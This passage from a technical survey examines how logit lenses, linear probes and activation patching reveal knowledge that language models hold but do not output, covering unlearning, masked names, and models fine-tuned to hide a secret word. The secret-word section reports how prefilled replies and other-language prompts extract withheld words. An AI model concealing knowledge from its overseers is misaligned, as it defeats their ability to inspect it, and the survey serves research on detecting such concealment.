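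The source language made a large difference. With Spanish words, Aya-23 had the right concept in an earlier layer 84.6% of the time on average, and 71.6% of its failures came after that step. With Telugu words, these figures fell to 25.3% and 17.5%. Aya-23 apparently failed to map most of the Telugu words to the right concept.

The measure favors the earlier layers, because it counts a match in any of several layers and dozens of languages, while the output has to match in one language. But accidental matches with the right meaning should be rare, so this bias probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

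When the lens shows an English "cat" in a middle layer, the concept is present, but the model may not have learned the Marathi word. The result therefore does not establish that the word is blocked, which the name "translation barrier" suggests. In the terms used here, it fits misalignment if the model has learned the word but the concept does not activate it, and absence if the model never learned it. Bafna and colleagues also ran four language pairs on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It solved about as many words internally as the smaller model but got more right in the output, which could simply mean that it had learned more words. A multiple-choice test of whether the models recognise the missing words would help to distinguish misalignment from absence.

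The same distinction applies to masked names. A lens might show "novelist" or a nationality just before a masked model writes "she". That would show that the model has identified the person, but not whether it can still retrieve the person's name.

### Words that models learn to withhold

Cywiński and colleagues ran the lens experiments that come closest to the case of a masked name, using models that hint at a secret word. They made 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each with its own word that never appeared in the training conversations. Training should therefore have lowered the word's logit, but the model had to represent the word in some form to give good hints.

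As with "smile", the word's probability often peaked in the late middle layers, at tokens such as "a" and "the", where a noun could come next. The models could still produce their words in the right context. When the team started a reply with a phrase like "My secret word is", the model completed it correctly in 2% of attempts at the start of a conversation and 57.5% after three rounds of the game. This dependence on context suggests diversion and rules out complete absence.

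In a follow-up study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found that training only on the guessing game had made the secrets unrealistically easy to read from the hidden states. They trained new models with ten times as much unrelated chat as game data. The lens still helped a smaller model guess the secret from replies that contained hints. Tokens read in the same way from the original Gemma did not help, so the signal came from the training.

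When the team asked for the secret directly, the lens and almost every other method mostly failed. A model can refuse such a question without using the secret, and the word was present internally in only a fraction of these replies. A researcher who applied the lens only to refusals might wrongly conclude that the model didn't know its word. They could make the same mistake with an unlearned model that has learned to refuse, so the test prompt should require the knowledge without asking the model to reveal it.

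The follow-up also suggests an obstacle specific to one token. Writing the start of the model's reply for it revealed other kinds of secrets more than 90% of the time, but worked less well for the secret words because training had strongly suppressed the English token. The method worked notably better when the prompt asked for the word in another language. This fits an offset against the English token that leaves the concept intact and lets the model express it through a different word. *Diff Mining* (2026) found a matching pattern by comparing logits between a trained model and its original. For the model hiding "smile", the comparison brought out related words such as "photos" and "selfies".

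Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined why narrow training is so easy to read. Their Activation Difference Lens subtracts the original model's hidden states from the fine-tuned model's:

δ = h_fine-tuned − h_original

They averaged this difference in the middle layer over 10,000 ordinary web texts, separately for each of the first five tokens, and interpreted it with Patchscopes and the logit lens. They also added it to the model's states to see what text the model would produce. Between 20% and 80% of the top Patchscopes tokens were related to the fine-tuning, even though the web texts were not. An AI agent with these results identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent that could only question the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

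The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. When every training document shares a theme, a model can reduce its loss by always keeping that theme active. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the trace considerably.

This method shows what a model was trained on, and most of the 33 models were free to talk about it, so the result isn't evidence for any of the four faults. It is mainly a warning for experiments that use narrow training text, such as the author test by Wang and colleagues. A lens on that model might show "author" or "novel" on almost any prompt. A name in the lens would be stronger evidence if it belonged to the author in the question and ranked above the other invented names.

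### Sums that never appear

A lens can sometimes locate a missing step. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) asked large open models questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, but the prompt contained a row of dots before the answer, which gave them extra positions at which to compute. Accuracy on such sums rose from 21.1% to 24.1% for DeepSeek V3 with 50 dots, and from 27.3% to 35.6% for Kimi K2 with 50 counting tokens.

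Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer at every dot and checked which number ranked highest. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not. They conclude that the model had retrieved the two facts but failed to add them.

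This result supports only the claim that the sum was absent. Part of it was unavoidable, because the lens nearly reproduces the model's answer close to the output and so can hardly rank the right sum first there when the answer is wrong. It is more informative that the sum did not appear in earlier layers either, unlike the correct labels in GPT-J, which later layers overwrote. The test was strict, since a sum ranked second counted as missing.

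Still, this negative reading is more convincing than one from a masked model would be. Nobody had trained DeepSeek V3 to avoid particular numbers, so there is no reason to distrust their rows in the unembedding matrix. The lens also found the sum in correct answers of the same kind, which shows that it can detect one. A Jacobian lens gave the strongest readings for both numbers and the sum at the same layers and positions. The researchers acknowledge that both lenses would miss a sum that the model stored in directions unrelated to number tokens.

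The same approach could work for invented authors. Researchers could describe an author without giving the name and apply the lens to three models: one trained normally on the names, one trained with the names masked, and one that never saw the text. They would first check that the lens shows the name in the normally trained model. In the masked model, the lens might then show the author's genre and nationality but not the name. If it showed neither genre nor nationality in the model that never saw the text, masked training would have taught the facts without the step that leads from them to the name.

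## What probes find in hidden states

A lens shows only information that lines up with word tokens. A model could hold a name, a verdict or a number in other directions, and researchers can search for these by fitting a probe to labelled examples. But this fitting makes a probe's success harder to interpret, because a classifier with thousands of adjustable weights may find patterns that the model never uses.

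### Fitting and testing a probe

To build a probe, researchers run the model on many texts for which they already know some property y, such as whether a statement is true. They save the hidden state h at a chosen layer and position for each text, leave the model unchanged and fit a logistic regression:

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · z + b), where z = (h − mean) / standard deviation

Here z is the hidden state with each entry rescaled, w and b are the probe's weights and bias, and the function σ turns the score into a probability. Researchers usually fit one probe per layer and report the best. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) deliberately uses a linear probe, which succeeds only if a flat boundary separates the two kinds of hidden state. If it succeeds, the model's layers must already have done the harder part of the computation that separates them. A large nonlinear probe could do some of that computation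 itself.

Even a linear probe has one weight for every entry of the hidden state, so it can fit almost any labels on a few hundred examples. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which they train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does well there, its success on the real property is weak evidence about the model. They also test the probe on new examples, which should differ from the training examples in more than wording. Villuri and colleagues therefore hold out whole argument structures, and *The Knowing-Saying Gap* holds out one type of error at a time.

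A probe can pass these tests by detecting the input's vocabulary, as the probes for medical text may have done. A text-only baseline, a classifier that uses the input text but not the hidden states, shows how well vocabulary alone predicts the labels.

The model's own margin is another baseline for a probe on the final state, because both are linear functions of that state. The margin's weights come from the unembedding matrix, while the probe's are learned from labelled examples. If the margin ranks the cases as well as the probe does, the information has reached the output.

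### Decodable and used

None of these controls shows that the model uses what the probe finds. In Peng and Nuchged's speech models, a classifier could identify the speaker's emotion from directions that hardly affected the answer. Researchers have to change the hidden states and observe the output to test whether the model uses this information.

A probe may also detect something other than what its label suggests. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B reason in writing about puzzles with several candidate answers. They took the hidden state just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and before it had named the right one. A probe trained to predict the candidate the model was about to name was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for guessing. A probe trained to predict the model's final answer was right only 22.1% of the time,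 close to its chance level of 18.6%.

The final answer became easy to decode only just before the model wrote it. Accuracy was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion and 85.7% one token before. A probe that seems to detect a decision may therefore detect only the next word. This does not always hold. With another model, task and type of probe, Han and colleagues found the final answer easier to decode than the next mention.

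They also checked whether the failed probe could have detected a signal. When they planted an artificial signal for the final answer in the hidden states, the probe detected it at a tenth of its full strength. A natural signal might look different, but without such a check, a failed probe is very weak evidence that the signal is absent.

The design of their probe would suit masked names. A classifier with one class per author could learn from its training examples that a certain nationality and genre belong to Roshni Rahman. It would then supply the very link from facts to name that the masked model may lack. Han and colleagues instead score how well a hidden state x matches the model's own vector a_k for each candidate:

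s_k = (U x) · (V a_k)

All candidates share the small matrices U and V, so researchers could fit them on some authors and test them on others. At the position where a name could go, researchers could use one such probe to detect the missing name and another to detect the word the model is about to write, such as "she".

### A verdict behind a threshold

Villuri and colleagues' smallest model answered YES to all 1,200 logical conclusions. These came from 30 argument structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. Half were invalid and differed from valid conclusions by a single change in meaning, usually an added or removed negation. The researchers trained probes on 29 structures, tested them on the remaining one and repeated this for every structure. They used only the training structures to choose which layer to probe, so the test results could not influence the choice.

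The probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the margin between YES and NO, 0.759 for word overlap between premises and conclusion, and 0.642 for a separate text encoder. Probes on the first few layers reached at most 0.60, which suggests that the model computed most of the signal in its middle layers.

Part of this signal reflects only how plausible a conclusion sounds. When the team removed the premises from the input, a probe could still separate true from false conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, because a negated sentence often sounds odd by itself. The best evidence that the model checks conclusions against the premises comes from false conclusions that use the same words but swap who does what. For these, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

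The threshold that raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81% worked on structures not used to fit it. The median margin worked equally well as a threshold, and finding it requires no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

Putting four solved examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin moved from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost zero, and accuracy rose to about 82%. The ranking by margin changed much less (the margins before and after had a correlation of 0.79). Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing and answer words, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93).

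However, a threshold can't correct every output error. When the answers were arbitrary letters instead of words such as YES and NO, a larger model's margin sometimes ranked almost every case in reverse, with an AUC of 0.03.

The 0.6-billion-parameter model had the offset before any chat training, so the offset did not come from training the model to withhold something. A masked or unlearned model could also have an offset that predates the masking or unlearning. Only a comparison with the model before that change would show whether the change caused the offset.

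The gap between probe and margin narrowed in larger models of the same family:

| | 0.6 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct when only YES or NO is allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Correct with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

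The largest model did worse than the middle one in free answers because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the logits. That is true in this task, but the remaining gap looks larger if we count errors. At 0.6 billion parameters, the margin puts 11.3% of valid-invalid pairs in the wrong order and the probe 3.6%. At 8 billion, the figures are 2.0% and 1.1%. A probe was right on 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the middle model misjudged. So some information is still lost before the output, even in models that rarely make mistakes.

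### Miscalibration, misalignment or absence

When a model's answers are no better than guessing, the margin and the probe together can distinguish three of the faults. A high margin AUC indicates an offset, which the study calls miscalibration. A margin AUC near 0.5 with a good probe indicates misalignment. If both values are low, a linear probe has nothing to recover.

The grid puzzles with the ant show that the test can come out negative, because the margin and the probe were both close to chance on the longer paths. Each false endpoint was the true endpoint of another path, so a probe that saw only the endpoint scored exactly 0.500. On paths of two or three moves, where the model could apparently work out part of the answer, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The model answered YES every time, so its answers could not have revealed this difference between short and long paths.

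Open-ended answers are much harder to test in this way. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions and trained probes to predict which ones were correct. Ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted this as well as the probes or better. For the 4-billion-parameter model, under the strictest definition of a correct answer, these features reached an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone could see in the text.

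Careless labeling made the problem worse. Some answers were labeled correct if they shared enough keywords with the reference, so the labels partly measured wording, and so did the probes trained on them. Testing the probes on held-out argument structures did not expose the error, because the probes worked on those too.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

Gekhman and colleagues tested for hidden knowledge with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled the model 1,000 times, collected its answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They then scored every candidate answer in several ways, including the probability that the model generates it and the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether it is right. They also scored candidates with a probe that read the model's hidden state after the question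 and the candidate answer.

The measure of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs of correct and wrong answers in which the correct one scores higher. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012, and never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". When asked to check answers, it rated "Volvo Buses" and the wrong "BMW Group" equally likely to be true. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so its K was 1. K was 0.625 for the "True" score and 0.375 for the probability of the answer.

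The gap of about 40% between internal and external knowledge seems to conflict with the finding that nearly all the information is already in the logits. A badly placed threshold can't explain the gap, because K compares answers to the same question and a constant offset cancels out. In the same relative terms, the gap between probe and margin in Villuri and colleagues' results is about 9% for their smallest model and 1% for the larger ones, compared with 14 to 57% for the factual questions.

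The tasks explain much of the difference. In the logic test, the prompt contains everything the model needs, and the larger models were so close to perfect that there was little room for a gap. The factual questions required memory and were hard, with only about 21% of the most probable answers correct. The studies also compare the probe with different measures. The "True" score is the closest equivalent of the YES–NO margin, and it was the best external score in every test. In Llama, it came much closer to the probe than the other scores. The studies therefore agree that a model's judgment of a given answer can reveal much more than its first choice of answer. They differ on how much more a probe can find, which seems to depend on the model and the task.

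The control that removed the premises would also be useful here. A probe given the candidates without the question would show how much the ranking depends on whether an answer looks plausible in general.

The probe in *Inside-Out* reads a hidden state that comes after the answer, so it measures recognition. This is true even for the answers that the probe ranked first but the model never produced in 1,000 samples. A model with masked names might well show the same pattern by design. It has learned to connect a name with the facts that follow it, so it may recognise that "Roshni Rahman" fits a description. That would not show whether any state leads to the name when the prompt does not contain it.

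A simple way to test production is to supply the start of the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on English questions with answers of at least two tokens. But the first token can also help a model guess. Someone who knows only that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris.

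To separate memory from guessing, Sok and colleagues also gave the models wrong first tokens that fit the type of answer and to which the model had assigned about the same probability as the correct one. The models continued the correct start more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. They evidently recognised some correct starts, but the effect is modest. They were usually even more confident when continuing their own wrong start, so searching over possible first letters helped little. For a masked name, the same control would compare "Roshni" with the first name of another invented author, after a prompt that only describes the person.

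A model's recall of a fact also depends on the context. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but they could not reliably answer questions about 25 to 33% of them without first reasoning at length. Such reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly.

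Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may consist of facts that a model would produce given the right context. They also found that models had more trouble when a question reversed the order in which the article introduced two things, but not when the question was multiple-choice. A masked model that picks the right author from a list could still be unable to supply the name.

### When every answer is "unknown"

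*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (Yan, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports a larger gap between hidden state and output in logic problems with three possible answers (true, false and unknown). On 1,000 problems worded unlike the training examples, Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" 999 times. A probe on the state just before the answer was right 83.0% of the time. The logits of the three words at the same position gave 57.4% accuracy, and the probability of the complete answer string gave 33.3%, which is chance. Probes trained on random labels were also near chance.

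To test whether the string scores still contained the answers, the team added a constant to each label's score. They chose the constants so that the three labels were predicted equally often on a separate set of problems. One constant was fixed at zero, so only two had to be fitted, and fitting them required no correct answers. In one problem whose correct answer was "true", the log-probability was −5.89 for "true" and −3.49 for "unknown". Adding 3.25 raised the score for "true" to −2.64, which made it the highest-scoring label.

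Accuracy on the 1,000 problems rose to 60.2%, with 371 answers newly right and 102 newly wrong. Fitting the constants on only 25 problems gave almost the same result. Balancing the labels can't by itself explain the improvement, because shuffling the corrected answers among the problems would bring accuracy back to about a third.

The correction recovered only part of what the probe found. On these problems, the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models reached 57% and 60%, while their probes reached 77% and 83%. Yan and colleagues' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that the original failures were a problem of expression that masked intact reasoning. The remaining errors could come from a readout that uses the wrong directions, or the probe could be using information that does not affect the model's answers.

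They also infer from the raw logits that the unembedding matrix is misaligned with the answer. But the probe fits a bias for each label, which the raw logits lack, so part of the difference between them may be another offset. Correcting the logits in the same way as the string scores would separate misalignment from an offset. On a different set of problems, the method helped small OLMo and Llama models but gave no reliable gain for two Pythia models.

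### Counting push-ups

Video models have a similar problem with numbers. In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) cut exercise videos into clips with 1 to 20 complete repetitions and asked models to count the repetitions. They trained a 20-class probe on the final hidden state from which the model produces its answer. On clips from new source videos, Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were off by 7.9 repetitions on average and the probe's by 3.1. For clips with 14 or more repetitions, the errors were 13.4 and 3.5. The gap was smaller for Cosmos-Reason2-8B, with errors of 3.9 for the model's answers and 2.5 for the probe.

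For Cosmos, the same kind of probe trained on shuffled labels was off by 6.6, no better than guessing. Clips with more repetitions tend to last longer, so the researchers adjusted for duration. After that adjustment, estimates from the probe trained on the real labels still correlated with the true count at 0.71, compared with 0.33 for the model's answers.

The answers clustered around a few numbers. Among the words "one" to "twenty", Qwen usually gave the highest score to "fifteen" and Cosmos to "eighteen". This looks like an offset in each number's score. Subtracting each number's average score would be a simple way to test this before trying to repair the output matrix.

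Another test used simple animations of a shape that flashed, swung or changed colour up to 20 times. The probes' counts were within one of the true number in over 90% of clips, while the models' answers were that close in less than 20%. Khoshnoodi and Bargal take this as evidence that the probes detect the repetitions themselves. But every animation lasted four seconds, so the number of repetitions also determined its speed, and a probe that only measured how fast the picture changed would have scored just as well.

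The video sampling raises another doubt. With the study's settings, both models should receive about 16 frames of a four-second clip. In 16 evenly spaced frames, a cycle that repeats 17 times can look exactly like one that happens once. A very low answer could therefore accurately describe the frames, and the probe's success at high counts may depend on small traces of how the clips were made.

The layer-by-layer results also do not show whether the models count at all. For Cosmos on real videos, a probe after the first of 36 layers was off by only 2.9, compared with 2.5 after the last. Most of the information the probe used was therefore available after one layer, perhaps as rough information about speed or length. Testing clips with the same count at different speeds, and with different counts at the same speed, would help to show whether the hidden states contain a count.

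### Image classifiers that forget a class

In image classifiers, researchers can compare an unlearned model directly with one that never saw the material. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, applied several unlearning methods to networks that sort pictures into classes. One method trains the network on the unwanted pictures with random labels. Afterwards, the network almost never named the forgotten classes. The team then fitted a new linear classifier to the network's last hidden features, using labelled pictures from all classes. The table shows how often this probe recognised the forgotten classes:

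| Forgotten classes | Original network | After random-label unlearning | Never trained on these classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 94.0% | 92.5% | 77.4% |
| 3 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 94.0% | 90.3% | 67.3% |
| 1 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 75.0% | 79.0% | 85.2% |
| 10 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 75.9% | 72.1% | 60.9% |
| 20 of 200 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 66.1% | 57.8% | 30.4% |

The last column is the baseline for the high scores after unlearning. A network that had never seen an aeroplane could still have features for wings and sky, and a probe can learn to recognise aeroplanes from those. In the first row, only the 15 points above this baseline are evidence that the network kept something from its training on the class. The third row shows no such excess. The difference is clearest when the network had to forget 20 classes, perhaps because the remaining pictures then helped less in building features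 for the missing ones.

After random-label unlearning on CIFAR-10, a less flexible probe better distinguishes the unlearned network from one that never trained on the forgotten class. Gao and colleagues also assigned each picture to the class with the nearest average feature vector. This method recognised the forgotten class in 80% of cases for the unlearned network and 47% for the network that never trained on it.

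The unlearning methods mostly worked by moving the weights of the final layer away from the features. In a well-trained classifier, the pictures of class k have features close to an average μ_k, and the weight vector w_k for that class points in the same direction. Under simplifying assumptions, the team proved that unlearning by raising the loss on class k reverses this vector:

w_k = −(1 − γ) μ_k, with γ between 0 and 1

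Pictures of the class then get a very low score for their own label, although their features haven't changed. In a direct test, the researchers let unlearning change only the final layer. With most methods, the network almost stopped naming a forgotten CIFAR-10 class but still recognised about 93% of the other pictures. The ability was certainly blocked here rather than missing, because all the earlier layers were unchanged.

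They then tied each weight vector to the average features of its class, so that unlearning could no longer just turn the vector away from them. Results varied widely. With random labels, the network still recognised 81% of pictures from the CIFAR-10 class it was meant to forget. With another method, recognition fell to 13% and the probe's accuracy to 31%, far below its accuracy on the network that had never seen the class. As with the medical models that Glarou and Jaggi trained, unlearning can make a subject harder to recover than if the network had never encountered it.

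A language model's final layer is less able to block a name, because the tokens that make up the name also occur in other words. Only a token that training masks or penalises everywhere could be blocked in exactly this way.

### Words that the prompt forbids

Instructions can stop a model from writing a word without further training. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe a scene without mentioning a particular concept. Probes detected the forbidden concept in the hidden states much more strongly than when the prompt did not mention it. They conclude that suppression changes what the model writes more than what it represents.

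But the forbidden concept was in the prompt, for example in the instruction "Do not mention white bear." When the probes read the states at the concept's own words, the average score before the first layer was 0.802 for prompts that forbade the concept, 0.802 for prompts that asked for it, and 0.219 for prompts without it. At that stage the network has only looked up the vectors of the input words, so the whole difference must come from the words themselves. In later layers, the scores for forbidden and requested concepts remained similar, though the forbidden ones were mostly slightly lower.

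A probe on the last token of the prompt seems to avoid this problem, but its scores may reflect how close that token is to the concept word. At layer 3, the probe scored forbidden concepts much higher than requested ones (0.667 against 0.366). In the published examples, the prohibition ends with the concept, while the request ends with "in the description".

Some prompts forbade any allusion to a large white mammal in arctic regions, without naming the animal. Probes found the concept in the hidden states for these prompts too, so they were not simply matching the forbidden word. But a model has to represent a bear in some form to understand the description, whether or not the prompt forbids mentioning it.

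The model's replies show little evidence that a forbidden concept leaks out in other ways. Replies were slightly closer in meaning to the concept when the prompt forbade it (similarity 0.285) than when the prompt didn't mention it (0.273). But they were even closer to the original concept when the prompt forbade something unrelated, such as flowers (0.297). The small rise could therefore be a general effect of prohibitions.

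This comparison isn't quite fair either, because the study excluded replies containing the forbidden word only from the group whose prompts forbade it, leaving 375 of that group's 408 replies. The exclusion may explain why the reported rate of forbidden words was exactly zero, and it lowers the similarity score for that group alone. Removing replies that name the concept from all groups would make the comparison more informative.

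A better probe would read the states while the model writes its reply, at places where the forbidden word could come next. It would also need a control prompt that mentions a white bear without requesting or forbidding it.

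## Changing activations: patching and steering

A probe cannot show whether the rest of the network uses the information the probe finds. To test this, researchers change the hidden state while the model runs, without changing the weights. If the missing output then appears, the layers after the change can still produce it. Whatever stopped the output must lie earlier in the network or in the part of the state researchers changed.

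### Three ways to change a state

Let h be the hidden state at one layer and position, and let d be a direction of length 1. Researchers use three operations:

- adding a vector: h′ = h + αd
- projecting one out: h′ = h − (d · h) d
- replacing a state: h′ = h_donor

Adding a direction d to a hidden state and projecting d out of it are both forms of steering. In the first, the number α scales the d that is added. The second sets the hidden state's component along d to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers usually get d from a probe's weights or from the difference between two average hidden states.

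Activation patching replaces a state with a donor state from another run or another model. Because it copies the whole state, it doesn't require choosing a direction, but it also doesn't show which part of the state mattered.

### An answer carried in from outside

Suppose a researcher adds αd to the final hidden state, where d is the unit vector along a name's row in the unembedding matrix. Ignoring the final normalisation, the name's logit rises by α times the length of that row. With a large enough α, the name becomes the top prediction in almost any model, including one that never learned it, because the added vector supplies the answer. Patching can also supply the answer, though this is harder to notice, because a state copied from a model that has learned the name may already contain it.

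Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, ran into this problem with image classifiers. They made networks forget one of ten classes with 12 different methods. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into many rarely active features, to find the features typical of the forgotten class. In the unlearned network, they moved each of these features past its value in the original network:

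h′_j = h_j + 10 (h_j,original − h_j)

Inserting values from a network that recognised birds, exaggerated by a factor of 10, raised accuracy on bird pictures from 0% to 100% in a network that had unlearned birds with random labels. Jang and colleagues conclude that most unlearning methods only suppress a class. But the same change raised accuracy from 0% to at least 95.7% in a network retrained without the bird pictures. They attribute this to features left over from pretraining on a much larger image collection, which may well be part of the explanation. The inserted values may also have supplied the missing information about birds. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, so the 100% is weak evidence that unlearning left the class intact.

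The most useful control is the retrained network, which never learned the answer. If a change also produces the answer there, the change probably supplied it. Random vectors of the same length show whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. Researchers can also use one fixed direction for many questions, since a single direction cannot contain a thousand different answers. *PIXEL* (2025) keeps answers out of its directions by deriving them from pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they encourage a property such as factual accuracy. Many other methods append a right or wrong answer to each question.

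What a successful patch shows depends on which model donates the state and which receives it:

| Donor | Recipient | What it means if the name appears |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Suppressed model | The layers after the patch can still output the name, but the suppressed model may be unable to form such a state |
| Suppressed model | Original model | The state may carry the name, or the original may have supplied it |
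| Suppressed model | Model that never learned the name | The state carries the name |
| Model that never learned the name | Original model | The original can supply the name by itself |

Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, tested how much knowledge the later layers need to contain. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on all the invented authors in TOFU and another on all but 5% of them. The second copy still predicted 61% of the tokens in answers about the omitted authors, because much of an answer is ordinary wording. When the team replaced its hidden state just before each token with the state from the first copy, accuracy rose to 100%. This is almost inevitable at the last layer, because little but the readout follows. The replacement also worked from an earlier layer onwards, which is more informative, though the depth of that layer varied widely between tokens.

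A model can therefore write a name it has never learned if a state points to that name. If states from the original model restored a masked model's output, that would be weak evidence that the masked model had kept the name.

Kim and colleagues also found that the logit lens was better than the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens at detecting that a state has reached this point. They suspect that the other two lenses, which require fitting, can predict a token before that token is fixed as the model's output.

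The same problem affects an earlier experiment by Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They made Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B unlearn well-known concepts and then restored parts of the original computation. A feed-forward network's output is a sum Σ m_i v_i, where v_i is unit i's output vector and m_i is its activity. Restoring the vectors v_i had almost no effect. Restoring the activities m_i in the last two or three layers brought the logits most of the way back to the original model's, with a recovery score of at least 0.8 out of 1.

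Hong and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is still in the vectors and that unlearning only changed how the model retrieves it. But the restored activities came from the original model as it answered the same question, so they already reflected the answer it was about to give. The experiment therefore shows that unlearning did little to the vectors, but not that the unlearned model could still select the right ones.

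### How deep unlearning goes

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, patch in the opposite direction, from the unlearned model into the original. They supply the question and the beginning of the answer, such as "The author's full name is", and replace the original's states at the positions that predict the name. For each layer ℓ, they measure how much this lowers the log-probability of the correct tokens:

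Δ_ℓ = average of [log p(token) without the patch − log p(token) with the patch]

If the unlearned state still carries the name, Δ_ℓ should be close to zero. But it can also be small because the original retrieves the name again from the question, whose states the patch leaves alone. The researchers therefore repeat the procedure with a donor that never saw the facts and compare the two drops:

r_ℓ = Δ_ℓ(unlearned) / Δ_ℓ(never trained), cut off at 0 and 1

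depth score = Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ(never trained) · r_ℓ / Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ(never trained)

The sums include only layers where the never-trained donor lowers the log-probability by more than 0.05, so a layer where the original model can repair the damage counts for little or nothing. A score of 1 means the unlearned model's states are as unhelpful as those of a model that never saw the facts, and a score of 0 means they are as good as the original's.

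To check the scale, the team used donors that had missed 10% or 50% of the facts, which scored 0.15 and 0.50 in the smallest model tested. The score also distinguished models trained with the facts from models trained without them, with an AUC of 0.971, higher than that of 19 other measures. A similar score that used the logit lens reached 0.927. A threshold of 0.77 separated the two groups best.

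The team then applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3.2 1B with various settings, which gave 150 models. The table shows the depth score of each method's best version, judged by forgetting, privacy and general ability without regard to depth:

| Method | What it trains the model to do | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Imitate its earlier output with the correct token's logit lowered | 0.87 |
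| AltPO | Prefer a plausible wrong answer | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | Make the correct answer unlikely, adjusted for length | 0.74 |
| IdkDPO | Prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer | 0.69 |
| RMU | Disrupt its hidden states on the subject | 0.67 |
| NPO | Make the correct answer less likely than before | 0.62 |
| GradDiff | Predict the correct answer badly | 0.52 |
| IdkNLL | Say "I don't know" | 0.25 |

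Only UNDIAL and AltPO are above the dividing line. Adding depth to the overall ranking left AltPO in first place and moved SimNPO ahead of NPO into second. UNDIAL came seventh of eight because the model's output probabilities still made it easy to tell that it had been trained on the facts.

Training a model to say "I don't know" hardly changed its internal knowledge of names. One IdkNLL model scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but only 0.03 on people's names and 0.04 on book titles. The test supplies the beginning of the answer, so it skips the point where the model would normally say that it doesn't know. A model that has only learned to start its reply differently therefore gets a low score, as if it had hardly changed. The same could be true of a masked model that has only learned to begin with "She".

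The researchers also give an example where the logit lens is misleading. One model had unlearned the genre "historical fiction" with IdkDPO. At layer 13 of 15, the lens version of the score indicated complete erasure, while patching gave a ratio of only 0.23. Unlearning had apparently moved the information into directions that the original model's later layers can read but the unembedding matrix cannot. However, this is not a clear case of blocked output, because the model had barely suppressed the answer once it had the right beginning. At the last layer, patching lowered the log-probability by only 0.44 per token, which leaves each correct token with about 65% of its original probability.

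As with Patchscopes, the original model may use its own knowledge to complete a partial clue. The never-trained donor corrects for this only if its states contain the same clue. A stricter test would patch the unlearned states into the never-trained model. The score can also make knowledge look absent when it is still there, because a very noisy state would ruin the original model's prediction even if the state still contained the name.

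### Noise on top of knowledge

RMU adds noise of this kind on purpose. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the method, whose full name is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It picks a layer ℓ and draws a random direction u once, before training. It then minimises

|h_ℓ(x) − c u|² on unwanted text + α |h_ℓ(x) − h_ℓ,original(x)|² on other text

The number c sets how far training pushes the states along u, and α sets how strongly it protects other subjects. Training changes only layer ℓ and the two layers before it. The loss does not refer to particular facts or answers, and *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises such methods for disturbing hidden states without regard to the features in them.

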